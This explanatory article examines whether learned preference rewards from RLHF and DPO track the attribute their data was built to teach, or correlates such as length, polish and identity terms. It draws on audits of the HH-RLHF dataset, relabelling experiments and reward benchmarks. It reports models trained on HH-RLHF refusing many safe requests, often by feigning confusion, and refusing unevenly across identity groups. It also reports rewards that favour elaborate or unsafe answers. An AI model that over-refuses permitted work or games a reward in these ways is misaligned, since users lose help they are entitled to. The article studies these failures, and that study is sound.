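# Testing whether a learned preference signal tracks the attribute its dataset was built to teach

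## What a preference signal is and what it means for it to track an attribute

Developers often want a language model's answers to have a property, such as helpfulness, harmlessness or truth, that nobody can write down as a formula. A common approach is to have people compare two responses to the same prompt and pick the one with more of the property. A training procedure turns many thousands of these choices into a numerical score, called the reward. The developers then adjust the model so that its responses score higher.

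A model's preference signal is whatever it has learned from comparisons that makes it score one response above another. The intended attribute is the property that the developers collected the comparisons to teach, such as harmlessness. A correlate is a feature that tends to accompany the intended attribute in the data without being part of it. For example, safe answers may happen to be short or to open with an apology, and helpful ones may happen to be long. The only label available in training is which response won, so the learned score may follow the attribute, the correlate or some blend of the two. Researchers disagree about what evidence would show which of these has happened.

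Hand-made rewards raise the same worry. *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) describes translation and summarisation systems of the 2010s that used word overlap with a reference text as a reward. They produced disfluent text full of the right words. Researchers were already learning rewards from preferences in the early 2010s. Work on games and robotics in 2017 extended this approach to deep neural networks, and by 2020 it was being used for summarisation. Learning from preferences replaced the hand-made formula with a learned one, but Gehrmann argues that learned rewards remain open to the same kind of failure.

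### From comparisons to a score

Each record in a preference dataset contains a prompt x, a chosen response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) collected preferences at Anthropic by having crowdworkers chat with a model that offered two replies at each turn. The workers marked which reply they preferred and how strongly. Bai and colleagues discarded the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally, so the data show which reply a worker preferred but not why or how strongly.

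Nearly everyone converts such records into a score with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. It gives each response a score r and makes the probability of winning depend only on the difference between two scores:

P(A beats B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. A lead of 1 gives 0.73 and a lead of 2 gives 0.88. Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable, which means minimising the Bradley–Terry loss, the average over the dataset of

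−ln σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

A pair adds 0.13 to the total before averaging if the chosen response scores 2 points higher than the rejected one, 0.69 if they tie, and 2.13 if the chosen response scores 2 points lower, so badly misordered pairs contribute the most. The loss has no term for harmlessness or any other attribute. Bai and colleagues found that, for a reward trained on helpfulness data alone, crowdworkers chose the higher-scoring response at very nearly the rate the formula predicts from the score difference. The score was therefore a good predictor of those workers' choices, which is a narrower achievement than measuring helpfulness.

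Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the score in a separate stage of training. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the usual sequence. Developers fine-tune a language model on good example answers, collect comparisons between its responses, and fit a reward to the comparisons. They then let the model generate new responses and adjust it to raise the average reward, minus a penalty of β times the model's distance from its starting point (the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another). The penalty is there partly because the reward is accurate only near the kind of response it came from. In this pipeline the reward is usually an explicit reward model, a language model with an added output layer that gives each response a single score. The network condenses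 prompt and response into a list of internal activations, h(x, y), and the added layer multiplies that list by learned weights u:

r_explicit(x, y) = u · h(x, y)

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, does without the separate reward model. It rests on a piece of algebra. For any reward r, the penalised objective of RLHF has a known best solution, a model π that gives each response the probability

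π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Here π_ref is the starting model and Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to one. Solving for r gives β ln[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β ln Z(x). Nobody can compute Z(x) cheaply for a language model, but it is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it drops out of the difference, and the Bradley–Terry loss needs only the difference. Developers can thus put the language model's own probabilities into the loss and train it on the comparisons directly. What the model has learned is then available as an implicit reward:

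r_implicit(x, y) = β ln[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

Suppose β is 0.1 and training has made the chosen response a thousand times more probable and the rejected response a thousand times less probable. The implicit rewards are then 0.69 and −0.69, and the model in effect gives the chosen response a 0.80 probability of being preferred. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* that explicit and implicit rewards can share the same data, loss and starting model and differ only in the final computation of the reward. Even so, they find that implicit rewards depend more on the particular words of a response.

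### Why the same choices fit many rewards

Comparisons never determine a unique reward, but some of the ambiguity is harmless. Adding 5 to the score of every response to one prompt leaves the differences between those scores unchanged, and Rafailov and colleagues show that two rewards that differ only by such a prompt-dependent amount predict the same choices and lead to the same optimised model. Raw scores on different prompts are therefore not comparable. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, had to add a term to the loss to keep scores near zero before they could combine several reward models.

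Several rewards may fit the data equally well, even with infinite data. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) explains that this ambiguity is acceptable for a given use if every reward that fits leads to the same result in that use. The prompt-dependent constant meets this condition when the reward is used for optimisation. A reward for safety and a reward for brevity fail it, even if they agree on every pair in the dataset, because optimising them would produce different models.

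Suppose a dataset has 1,000 harmlessness comparisons in which annotators always choose the safer response, and the safer response is also the shorter one in 800 of them. A scorer that always picks the shorter response gets 80% right on held-out pairs from the same source, but 0% on the 200 pairs where the safer response is longer. On a balanced set, where the safer response is the shorter one half the time, it gets 50%, no better than chance. The table adds two other scorers. One judges safety but makes random errors on a fifth of pairs. The other judges safety correctly in the half of pairs where it is obvious, regardless of length, and uses length in the rest.

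| Scorer (invented figures) | Held-out pairs, same source | Conflicting pairs only | Balanced set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length only | 80% | 0% | 50% |
| Safety, with random errors | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Safety where obvious, otherwise length | 90% | 50% | 75% |

The length-only scorer and the scorer that judges safety with random errors have the same held-out accuracy. The mixed scorer has higher accuracy than both, although it does much worse than the scorer with random errors where safe answers are long. A scorer can also be well calibrated without tracking safety. If the length-only scorer always scores the shorter response 1.39 higher, it predicts an 80% chance that this response wins, and it is right 80% of the time.

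Ten times as many pairs would not change any figure in the table for these scorers either, if the proportions stayed at 80 to 20. The conflicting pairs do contain the information needed to tell safety from length, and a scorer that estimated safety perfectly would have the lowest loss. But if length is easy for a network to compute and safety is hard, the network lowers its loss by using length wherever its estimate of safety is uncertain. More data may improve that estimate, but length remains useful as long as the estimate is imperfect.

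*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) describes when comparisons would avoid this problem. It treats the pair of responses shown to a rater as a treatment, as in a medical trial, and the rater's choice as the outcome. The true score differences can then be recovered under two main conditions. The first is that no hidden factor influences both which pairs a rater sees and how that rater chooses, and the second is that every combination of the relevant features occurs in the data. The first condition fails easily when raters write their own prompts. For example, medical experts ask niche questions, get answers full of jargon, and may also like jargon more than other people do. The second fails when two features always occur together, because no amount of data can then separate their effects. If the features are strongly but imperfectly correlated, their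 effects can be separated in principle, but doing so takes a lot of data.

A stronger claim comes from Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, who prove that reliance on correlates can survive unlimited data. They analyse DPO for a simplified model whose score is a weighted sum of features, some of which determine the quality of a response while others merely correlate with it, and they assume score differences small enough for σ to be almost a straight line. Write μ for the average feature difference between chosen and rejected responses, and Σ for the average of the products of those differences. Training then settles on weights θ that satisfy

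Σθ = (2/β)μ

where θ counts from the starting model's weights. The solution generically puts nonzero weight on correlates, through two channels. Chosen responses may simply have more of the correlate on average. Or the correlate may vary together with the features that matter, in which case some of the weight due to them leaks across. Since μ and Σ describe the source of the data and not the size of the sample, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, conclude that further comparisons from the same distribution do not remove the reliance.

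"Generically" allows an important exception. It holds when the choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, the model's features fully capture the intended attribute, and the correlate doesn't help predict choices once those features are known. The two channels in the equation above then cancel, and the weight on the correlate is zero, as in any correctly specified logistic regression. So the theorem is best read as a result about data or features that don't meet these conditions. Natural preference data very probably don't meet them, because a network represents an attribute like harmlessness only partially and annotators' choices don't follow the formula exactly.

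The experiments fit that reading. *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, the plain-language account of the same work, reports that a small neural network trained on a synthetic task was about 25% accurate when the researchers reversed the correlations at test time. Its accuracy stayed there as they raised the training set from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs. They also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, to recommend hotels from data in which irrelevant details such as lobby size correlated almost perfectly with true value. It chose correctly 92% of the time while the correlation held, 74% once they removed it and 64% once they reversed it. Moya and colleagues deliberately built in extreme correlations, so the results show that the mechanism exists but are weak evidence of how large its effect is in ordinary datasets.

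The evidence from human preference data is more indirect. Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models per task at each of three model sizes, combining five pretraining seeds with five fine-tuning seeds and changing nothing else. On held-out summarisation comparisons, the largest models averaged 71.4% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, so accuracy barely distinguished them. Yet when two models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 candidate summaries, they disagreed more than half the time. Some of that disagreement is probably trivial, since several of the 16 may be about equally good. But reward models from other pretraining runs also gave the winning outputs markedly lower scores than the model that had picked them did, which is harder to dismiss. The comparisons did not fully determine what the models learned to reward, which also depended on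 the pretraining seed.

Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) reach a more hopeful result in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*. They prove that the factors behind the intended preference can be identified from data, even without a measured proxy for the spurious ones. The proof assumes a particular account of how both kinds of hidden factors generate the text. The result is consistent with the pessimistic ones because the missing information comes from assumptions about the text that the comparisons cannot confirm.

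### Four meanings of "tracks the attribute"

A reward can fit its data and still follow the wrong attribute, so showing that it follows the right one requires evidence beyond a good fit. What counts as evidence depends on what "tracks" means. Researchers use the word, or its equivalents, for four different relations, and each has its defenders.

The simplest sense of tracking is agreement. A reward tracks harmlessness in this sense if it ranks responses as independent judgements of harmlessness would. Those judgements are held-out attribute labels, which concern the intended attribute itself, cover examples from outside the training set, and are made independently of the training comparisons. After checking that their scores predicted crowdworkers' choices, Bai and colleagues turned to this kind of agreement and asked whether the models preferred helpful and harmless behaviour "according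 to some independent standard". Agreement is easy to measure on natural text, but it depends heavily on which text is used, as the length-only scorer's 80%, 0% and 50% illustrate.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar treat tracking as a causal "what if" question. The reward should change when the attribute changes and everything else stays fixed. To test this, researchers write counterfactual pairs, two versions of a response meant to differ only in that attribute, and estimate a treatment effect, the average change in reward caused by changing the attribute. The same technique can show that the reward responds to a correlate of the attribute. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) isolated features such as verbosity this way and found that the models' preferences went against the human majority in 39.4% of evaluations. Changing only one attribute is difficult, however. For example, rewriting a dangerous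 answer as a safe one tends to alter its length and tone as well.

A third group tests whether the network represents the attribute internally and whether the score depends on it. They usually use a probe, a simple classifier or direction fitted to the internal activations to read out an attribute. A successful probe is not enough, as the formula for the explicit reward shows. If making a response safer shifts the activations h by some vector v, the score shifts by u · v, which is zero when u and v are perpendicular. The probe can then read safety off the activations perfectly even though the score does not depend on it. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026), for example, looks for what a score depends on using sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once.

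Developers mostly care about the model they end up with, so one way to judge a reward is to optimise against it and check whether the responses have more of the attribute. The optimisation may be full reinforcement learning or only best-of-N, which samples N responses and keeps the one the reward scores highest. Bai and colleagues called the performance of their RLHF-trained models "more relevant" than that of the reward models behind them. Optimisation also exposes faults in the reward that don't show up on ordinary text, because it moves the model toward responses that were rare or absent in the comparisons. When Eisenstein and colleagues optimised summaries for factual consistency, the summaries became too short, and assistants optimised for helpfulness fell into formulaic answer formats.

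The length-only scorer in the invented example satisfies some of these relations but not others. It agrees with safety labels on 80% of pairs from the original source, but its treatment effect for safety at constant length is zero. The underlying network may well represent safety from its pretraining without the score depending on it. Optimising the score would shorten replies until the model returned almost nothing, which would make it harmless. Someone who measured agreement, or the harmlessness of the optimised model, could therefore call this reward a success, while someone who edited single attributes or traced the score through the network would call it a failure. A reward may also respond correctly to every edit of an ordinary response and still give high scores to strange responses that only heavy optimisation would find.

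A reward may also fail all four tests because the comparisons themselves do not express the intended attribute, even if the reward was learned correctly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, gives the example of data in which every rejected response is obviously bad. Such data may teach a coarse habit of refusal or a preference for certain formats, but nothing subtle about truthfulness. Annotators may also interpret the attribute differently from the researchers. Bai and colleagues let their crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, and the researchers' own labels on some of the same comparisons matched the workers' only about 63% of the time. A reward that reproduced the workers' choices perfectly would have matched the researchers' labels no more often on those comparisons.

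## Whether the training data express the attribute at all

The easiest way to check whether a reward model could learn harmlessness from a dataset is to read the comparisons before training. A pair carries information about an attribute only if the two responses differ in it and the annotator's choice depends on that difference. If someone asks how to rob a shop and both replies give equally good instructions, the annotator's choice provides no information about harm. If one reply is a refusal but the annotator picks whichever is longer, the pair trains the model to prefer length. A model trained on many such pairs might still favor harmless replies because it learned something about harmlessness in pretraining, but the labels would not train it to do so.

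In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) distinguish a dataset's measurable preferences, which are the ways its paired responses differ, from its expressed preferences, which are the differences that predict which response wins. They illustrate measurable preferences with PRISM and Community Alignment, two datasets whose annotators had the same instruction to start conversations about values. PRISM's creators drew responses from 21 language models, and the responses differ mostly in style, tone and whether they engage with the question. Community Alignment's creators asked a single model for four answers with diverse values, and those answers differ in the advice and values they contain. Annotators can't express a preference between values when both responses contain the same ones.

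Reading the data can also reveal faults that testing on held-out comparisons from the same source would miss, because those comparisons would have the same faults. Splitting the data doesn't solve this. Bai and colleagues trained separate reward models on two halves of their dataset and warned that both might fail in the same way.

### How Anthropic collected the Helpful and Harmless comparisons

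The dataset that Bai and colleagues built, often called HH-RLHF, is a useful case because at least three groups outside Anthropic have examined it. It is also influential. Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, report that it had been cited more than 1,000 times and used to train more than 200 models. Fewer than half of the 100 prominent citing papers they surveyed were about safety, and many of the others used the dataset as a general benchmark for preference optimisation. In 2026, Movva and colleagues included it among seven widely used feedback datasets, which shows that researchers were still using it but not how many models developers now train on it.

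For the helpful part, crowdworkers asked a model for assistance and chose the better of two replies. For the harmless part, they tried to provoke the model into helping with a harmful plan or using toxic language, and at each turn they marked the more harmful of two replies. They had no definition of harm. The other reply entered the dataset as the preferred, "harmless" one. The conversation then continued from the more harmful reply, so later turns often started from an already harmful conversation.

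Bai and colleagues chose this design to explore their models' weaknesses thoroughly. In early trials, workers had sometimes got confused when they had to both provoke harm and pick the least harmful reply. The drawback was that workers never looked for a good reply to a harmful request. The first round produced about 44,000 helpfulness and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons, and later rounds added only about 2,000 harmlessness comparisons.

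As a result, some of the project's early models recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues reasoned that a reply like "I can't answer that" is probably enough for a very high harmlessness score. The data contained little guidance on more sophisticated replies, such as explaining why a request is harmful or trying to talk the person out of it. The researchers advised other developers to have workers pick the best reply instead.

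### What the preferred "harmless" replies contain

Chehbouni and colleagues checked how often the preferred reply was harmless in its own right. They read 400 conversations to draw up categories, then labelled a random tenth (about 4,200) of the 42,000 preferred replies in the harmless part of the dataset. They recorded only what the preferred reply did and did not dispute the workers' idea of harm.

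Only 11.8% of the preferred replies were acceptable, meaning that the model declined for safety reasons or explained what was wrong with the request. Another 44.5% were harmless because the model failed to answer. It produced nonsense, repeated the question, asked for more information or said it didn't understand. The remaining 43.7% were harmful and won only because the alternative was worse. In one conversation, a user posing as a detective wants to frame a homeless man for murder. The preferred reply asks whether the user has any homeless friends to choose from instead, and the rejected reply suggests accusing the man of an earlier killing as well.

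The prompts are uneven too. Some workers asked about violent crimes, while one asked what the model would write in alphabet soup. Training gives comparisons from both kinds of prompt the same weight.

With 4,200 items, sampling error is at most about 1.5 percentage points, so the main uncertainty is in the judgements. The researchers labelled each item themselves, once. When they relabelled 400 items, the totals barely changed (184 and 183 failures to answer, 162 and 170 harmful replies, 54 and 60 acceptable ones). Agreement on individual items was only moderate, however, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.50, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The overall proportions are therefore more reliable than any single label.

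These categories describe only the preferred reply. When a confused reply is preferred to a harmful one, the label is still correct with respect to harm. Confusion correlates with preference only if it is more common among preferred replies than among rejected ones, and the audit doesn't report how common it is among rejected replies. Chehbouni and colleagues' training experiments bear on this more directly.

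### What models learned from the data

They trained three older models without extensive safety training: GPT-2 large, Pythia 2.8B and OPT 2.7B. Each model first learned to imitate the preferred replies and was then trained with DPO. One version of each model was trained on only the helpful part of the data, and another on the full dataset. A third, "filtered" version was trained without any comparison whose prompt contained one of 50 identity terms, such as "Muslim" or "young", which removed about 4% of the training set.

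The researchers then ran XSTest, a set of 250 safe prompts that can sound dangerous and 200 unsafe ones. They sampled 25 short responses to each prompt and detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry".

| Refusal rate, safe prompts / unsafe prompts | Helpful part only | Full dataset | Filtered dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | 0.1% / 0.1% | 33.7% / 61.2% | 23.2% / 49.2% |
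| Pythia 2.8B | 0.1% / 1.4% | 16.0% / 44.2% | 17.2% / 39.3% |
| OPT 2.7B | 0.1% / 1.0% | 26.0% / 62.5% | 21.4% / 59.3% |

The harmless part clearly taught the models something about harm, since every model trained on it refused unsafe prompts far more often than safe ones. But it also taught them to turn down many safe requests, often by saying they didn't understand. The word "sorry" appeared in 20% of the responses from GPT-2 trained on the full dataset, compared with 0.1% for the helpful-only version. When the researchers asked how to terminate a contract, Pythia trained on the full dataset apologised, said it didn't understand and asked them to rephrase the question. The phrase search counts such replies as refusals, so the table doesn't separate cautious responses from confused ones.

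These results can't show how much of the change came from the preference signal. The first training stage had the models copy preferred replies. In the harmless part of the data, nearly half of those replies failed to answer, so copying alone could have taught the models to apologise. Separating the effects of copying and the preference signal would require comparing each model before and after DPO.

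Refusals also varied sharply by identity group. The researchers put each of the 50 identity terms into prompts about discrimination. GPT-2 trained on the full dataset refused 92% of the safe prompts that mentioned African Americans and 88% of those that mentioned Hispanic people, but only 20% of those with "older" and 30% of those with "young". This pattern roughly matches the data, where "Muslim" and "Jewish" appear more often in the harmless part and "old" and "young" more often in the helpful part. A model could lower its loss by treating the mention of certain groups as a sign of harm.

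Training on the filtered version tests that explanation. Without the comparisons that mentioned identity terms, GPT-2 refused fewer safe prompts for almost every group, which supports the explanation. But the table shows that filtering also lowered refusals of unsafe prompts in all three models. The gap between unsafe and safe refusals barely changed for GPT-2 (27.5 to 26.0 points) and OPT (36.6 to 37.9), and it shrank for Pythia (28.2 to 22.2). Filtering seems to have made the models less likely to refuse in general, but no better at recognising harm. This is unsurprising, since many of the deleted prompts were racist and taught the attribute along with the correlate. Chehbouni and colleagues say they did not intend the filtered data as an improved dataset.

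All three models are small and old. Bai and colleagues found that larger reward models handled helpfulness and harmlessness together better than small ones, so the exact refusal rates would probably differ in current systems.

### Automatic descriptions of what a dataset rewards

Hand-labelling thousands of responses is slow, and people mostly find what they thought to look for. Movva and colleagues' three-step method first finds the differences between responses, then describes them.

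1. An embedding model turns each response into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. Subtracting one response's list from the other's represents how the two differ. A sparse autoencoder then learns to rebuild these differences from 32 features, with about four active in any one pair. The sign of a feature shows which response has more of it.
2. A language model looks at five pairs in which a feature is strong and writes a short description of it, such as "uses emojis". To check the description, another language model reads 300 other pairs and marks which response fits it better. The researchers keep the description only if these marks correlate significantly with the feature.
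3. A logistic regression estimates how each feature relates to the annotators' choices at a given length:

P(A wins) = σ(α + βz + γℓ)

Here z is the feature's value and ℓ is the difference in word count. The researchers convert β into a change in win rate, which is easier to interpret.

In HH-RLHF, going along with a violent or illegal request lowered a response's win rate by 14 points, so the dataset does express a preference against harm, along with other preferences. A neutral tone without profanity raised the win rate by 14 points, and a generic closing question such as "Anything else?" raised it by 8. Expressing uncertainty or deflecting the question lowered it by 14 points, which seems to contradict the audit's finding that failures to answer often won. But Movva and colleagues analysed the helpful and harmless parts of the dataset together, and the helpful part is about three times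 as large, so evasion could easily lose in the whole dataset and still win in the harmless part.

The method found a more worrying pattern in LMArena, a website where the public votes between two models' answers. Refusing the user's request lowered the win rate by 31 points, the largest effect in that dataset. In the examples where the refusal feature was strongest, the refusals were appropriate responses to toxic requests, and voters overwhelmingly chose the unsafe alternative. A developer who mixed LMArena votes with HH-RLHF would be training on opposite preferences about refusal.

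In Community Alignment, mentioning environmental sustainability lowered the win rate by 34 points. The annotators were probably rejecting irrelevant answers. In the pairs, people had asked for things like an outfit for a formal event or help building a website, and one of the answers contained a lecture about sustainability instead. Hostility to environmentalism is a less likely explanation, because 75% of the annotators described themselves as centrist or left-leaning. A reward trained on their choices might still penalize answers for discussing sustainability when the user asked about it.

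*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis and colleagues, 2025) infers written principles from choices, whereas Constitutional AI starts with written principles and uses a model to apply them. A language model reads individual pairs and proposes principles that might explain the choices. The method then groups similar principles, tests them with AI annotators and produces a short list. Movva and colleagues compared the ten leading features from this method and from their own on each of five datasets. Of their 50 features, 43 significantly predicted choices, against 28 for *Inverse Constitutional AI*, which also missed the LMArena voters' preference for unsafe answers. However, they developed one of the two methods, and their comparison favours narrow, distinct features over broad principles. When a single regression included both methods' features on a safety dataset, eight principles from *Inverse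 Constitutional AI* remained significant, against four features from the other method.

Both methods identify features that correlate with winning, but those features may not be why a response won. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) give the example of a student who picks Brown University over Penn State. The student presumably likes small classes, but the choice fits a preference for names early in the alphabet just as well. After each choice, their system shows people what it has inferred about their preferences and lets them correct it. In experiments on moral dilemmas and films, with about 450 participants each, the corrections improved predictions of later choices. HH-RLHF has no record of its workers' reasons, so nobody can now recover them. The distinction matters less for Movva and colleagues, because a model can learn a feature from the data whether or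 not it caused the annotators' choices.

### What relabelling changes

If the data determine what a reward model learns, changing the labels should change the reward. Liu, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Elephant in the Room*, asked GPT-4 to choose the better response in each HH-RLHF pair four times, without regard to the original label. In a training file of about 76,000 pairs, GPT-4 chose the originally preferred response at least three times out of four for 68% of pairs and consistently chose the other response for 27%.

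The harmlessness test set was worse. GPT-4 agreed with the labels on 799 of its 2,307 pairs, reversed 485 and set aside 903 as toxic. Liu and colleagues define a toxic pair as one whose preferred response is toxic, but they prompted GPT-4 to use the category when both responses were toxic or harmful. Under either definition, GPT-4 judged the preferred response harmful in about 39% of pairs, close to the 43.7% that the audit found using a different judge.

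The workers judged harm alone, but the prompt told GPT-4 to value helpfulness and harmlessness equally, so the 485 reversals are not necessarily mistakes by the workers. If a worker preferred a confused reply to a useful but slightly risky one, the worker may have been right about harm and GPT-4 right about overall quality.

Liu and colleagues then removed the toxic, ambiguous, duplicate and empty pairs and trained two models with DPO on what remained. Their average scores were 0.8 points higher on harmlessness prompts and 0.3 to 0.4 points higher on helpfulness prompts than after training on the original data. The scores came from another reward model, Starling-34B, which agreed reasonably well with human ratings elsewhere in the study but may also track features other than harmlessness and helpfulness. The experiment also combined deletion with relabelling, so it can't show which helped.

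Movva and colleagues trained a reward model on the original LMArena votes and tested it on the safety questions of RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models. It got 8.9% right, compared with 25% for random guessing, so it had learned to prefer unsafe answers. They then swapped the preferred and rejected responses in the 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest and retrained the model. Accuracy on the safety questions rose to 46.2%, still less than half, with no significant change on the other questions. The votes came from two public releases of roughly 100,000 and 140,000 comparisons before filtering, so a small minority of labels had a large effect on what the reward model learned about safety.

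### Whether a flawed dataset can still teach the attribute

A preference label can be useful even when the preferred reply is harmful. Vague advice on burglary is less harmful than precise advice, and a reward model can learn from the contrast. Chess ratings similarly put beginners and grandmasters on one scale, though they rarely play each other, because a chain of games between players of intermediate strength connects them. In preference data, most responses appear in only one comparison, so the reward model's own features have to provide the links. If the same features represent what makes burglary advice and bomb-making advice worse, thousands of choices between bad and less bad replies could teach the model a general scale of harm.

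There is evidence that HH-RLHF teaches harmlessness. Bai and colleagues tested their reward models on Bot Adversarial Dialogues, a separate collection of a few thousand conversations in which each AI reply is labelled as harmful or not. The harmful replies received significantly lower scores, even though the reward models had been trained only on comparisons between replies, and the replies in their training data probably looked quite different. Chehbouni and colleagues gave GPT-2 toxic text to continue. The chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts was 54% after training on the helpful part of the dataset and 16% after training on all of it. Both results could still have a cruder explanation, such as that the models learned to avoid profanity, which HH-RLHF also rewards.

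The argument is weakest for the best replies. Choices between bad and less bad replies contain little information about whether a thoughtful refusal is better than "I don't understand", and optimisation pushes a model towards the replies where that matters. Comparisons also determine only the differences between scores, so deciding whether a reply is good enough requires judging it separately. BeaverTails, another safety dataset, has both kinds of label. Annotators checked each answer against 14 categories of harm, then ranked answers separately for harmlessness and helpfulness. By the harm labels, 45% of the preferred answers were still harmful, much as in HH-RLHF, but users of BeaverTails can identify them.

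A list of features that describes the data well may still miss much of what a reward model learns from it. Movva and colleagues compared how well their 32 features and a trained reward model predicted annotators' choices, using AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect prediction. On LMArena the features reached 0.700 and the reward model 0.716, so the features accounted for 93% of the reward model's improvement over chance. On HH-RLHF the figures were 0.587 and 0.789, so the features accounted for only 30%. Part of the difference may lie in how well a response fits its prompt, since the features come from the responses alone. The features therefore miss most of what the reward model learns from HH-RLHF, which could include unknown correlates or a better grasp of harmlessness than the features suggest.

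A feature that predicts the labels may also have little influence on the reward if another feature is easier for the network to use. Reward models that Eisenstein and colleagues trained on identical comparisons learned different things, depending on their pretraining. In the LMArena experiment, a feature found in the data did control the reward, but Movva and colleagues could establish this only by retraining the reward model and testing it on separate safety questions.

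## Scoring the reward on independent labels of the attribute

Movva and colleagues had to test their reward model on separate safety questions to find out that it preferred unsafe answers. Those questions had held-out attribute labels, which are judgements of the intended attribute made independently of the training comparisons. Scoring a reward against such labels is a popular way to check it. The labels concern the property that developers care about, so nobody has to infer that property from what annotators liked. The test is easy to run, because it needs only a score for each response and no access to the training data or the network's internals. It is also repeatable. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) ran the same items on more than 100 reward models in *RewardBench 2*.

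### From labels to accuracy

Testers begin by choosing an audit distribution, the fixed set of prompts and responses on which they will test the reward. It shouldn't overlap with the training data. Labellers then judge each response for the attribute without knowing how the reward scored it or whether anyone preferred it. For harmlessness, they might ask whether a reply would help someone hurt another person. Scores on different prompts aren't comparable, so the testers pair up responses to the same prompt that have different labels. They then count how often the reward gives the higher score to the response with more of the attribute:

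accuracy = (pairs in which r(x, y_more) > r(x, y_less)) / (all pairs)

Guessing gets 50% of pairs right. Some benchmarks ask the reward to pick one right response out of four, and guessing then gets 25%.

A single accuracy figure can hide reliance on a correlate, so careful testers divide the pairs into cells. In the agreement cell, the suspected correlate favours the same response as the attribute does. In the conflict cell, it favours the other one. If a share p of the pairs is in the agreement cell, then

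overall accuracy = p × (accuracy in agreement cell) + (1 − p) × (accuracy in conflict cell)

The hypothetical scorer that judged safety where it was obvious and otherwise used length was right on every agreeing pair and half of the conflicting ones. Its accuracy was therefore 90% where p was 0.8 and 75% on the balanced set. The 50-point gap between agreeing and conflicting pairs is more informative than either total, because a reward that follows the attribute but makes random mistakes has no such gap, whatever its error rate.

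Accuracy on a random held-out portion of the training comparisons can't replace this test, because that portion has the same p as the rest and so shares the data's faults. Scoring only its conflicting pairs would fix that problem, but the labels would still record only which response won. Wherever an annotator picked a short, unsafe reply over a long, safe one, the reward would be marked wrong for preferring the safe one.

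The cell method can only test for correlates that testers already suspect. Conflicting pairs may also differ from the others in further ways, for example if short harmful replies tend to be subtler than long ones. Conflicts can also be rare in natural text. If only 40 of 1,000 pairs conflict, the margin of error on that cell is about 15 points either way, so some benchmark builders create conflicting pairs on purpose.

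### How public benchmarks build their items

RewardBench (Lambert and colleagues, 2024) collects pairs of responses from existing test sets for chat, reasoning and safety. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) object in *RM-Bench* that such benchmarks typically pair a strong model's response with a weak model's. The better response is then usually also more polished, so a reward could score well by tracking polish.

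RM-Bench is designed to separate the two. For its chat questions, GPT-4o wrote a correct answer and the researchers used a special prompt to insert a factual error into a copy. In one item, the correct sentence describes Schrödinger's cat as an illustration of quantum superposition, and the copy changes "superposition" to "entanglement". One reward model scored the correct sentence 4.48, the wrong one 4.47, and a longer version of the wrong one 4.66. The labels come from unit tests for code and from known answers for maths.

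Each right and wrong answer comes in three styles: concise, detailed plain text, and detailed text with Markdown formatting such as headings and bullet points. Every prompt therefore provides nine comparisons:

| | Wrong answer concise | Wrong answer detailed | Wrong answer detailed, with Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right answer concise** | normal | hard | hard |
| **Right answer detailed** | easy | normal | hard |
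| **Right answer detailed, with Markdown** | easy | easy | normal |

The easy comparisons are an agreement cell for elaborate style, and the hard ones are a conflict cell. Chance is 50% in each. In 2024 the top-ranked reward model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, scored 89.0% on easy comparisons, 74.7% on normal ones, where the styles match, and 46.6% on hard ones. A 13-billion-parameter reward model trained on 2023 votes from Chatbot Arena (now LMArena) scored 87.0%, 54.2% and 15.5%. It was barely above chance when the styles matched, so the benchmark mostly detected its preference for elaborate answers.

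Those figures are now out of date. *Skill-RM* (2026), which introduces a language-model judge of the same name, lists an average RM-Bench score of 92.8% for a newer Skywork model of the same size. The average gives the three difficulty levels equal weight, so the model scored at least 78.4% on hard comparisons, even if it made no mistakes elsewhere. Length and Markdown evidently no longer cause large errors in the best reward models on this benchmark, but other correlates still might. Liu, Yao and colleagues noticed that one reward model strongly favored code without any explanation, a preference that RM-Bench doesn't measure.

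Developers may also tune their models to a public benchmark. Malik and colleagues found that RewardBench scores predicted RewardBench 2 scores less well for other developers' reward models than for models they trained themselves, which may be a sign of such tuning. Most RewardBench 2 prompts are previously unreleased questions from real users, and leading models score about 20 points lower on it than on RewardBench. Its responses come from 20 models because reward models slightly favour text from the language model they were built on. The newer Skywork model scored 84.1% when the benchmark came out, and the best score in *Skill-RM* a year later was only 85.0%.

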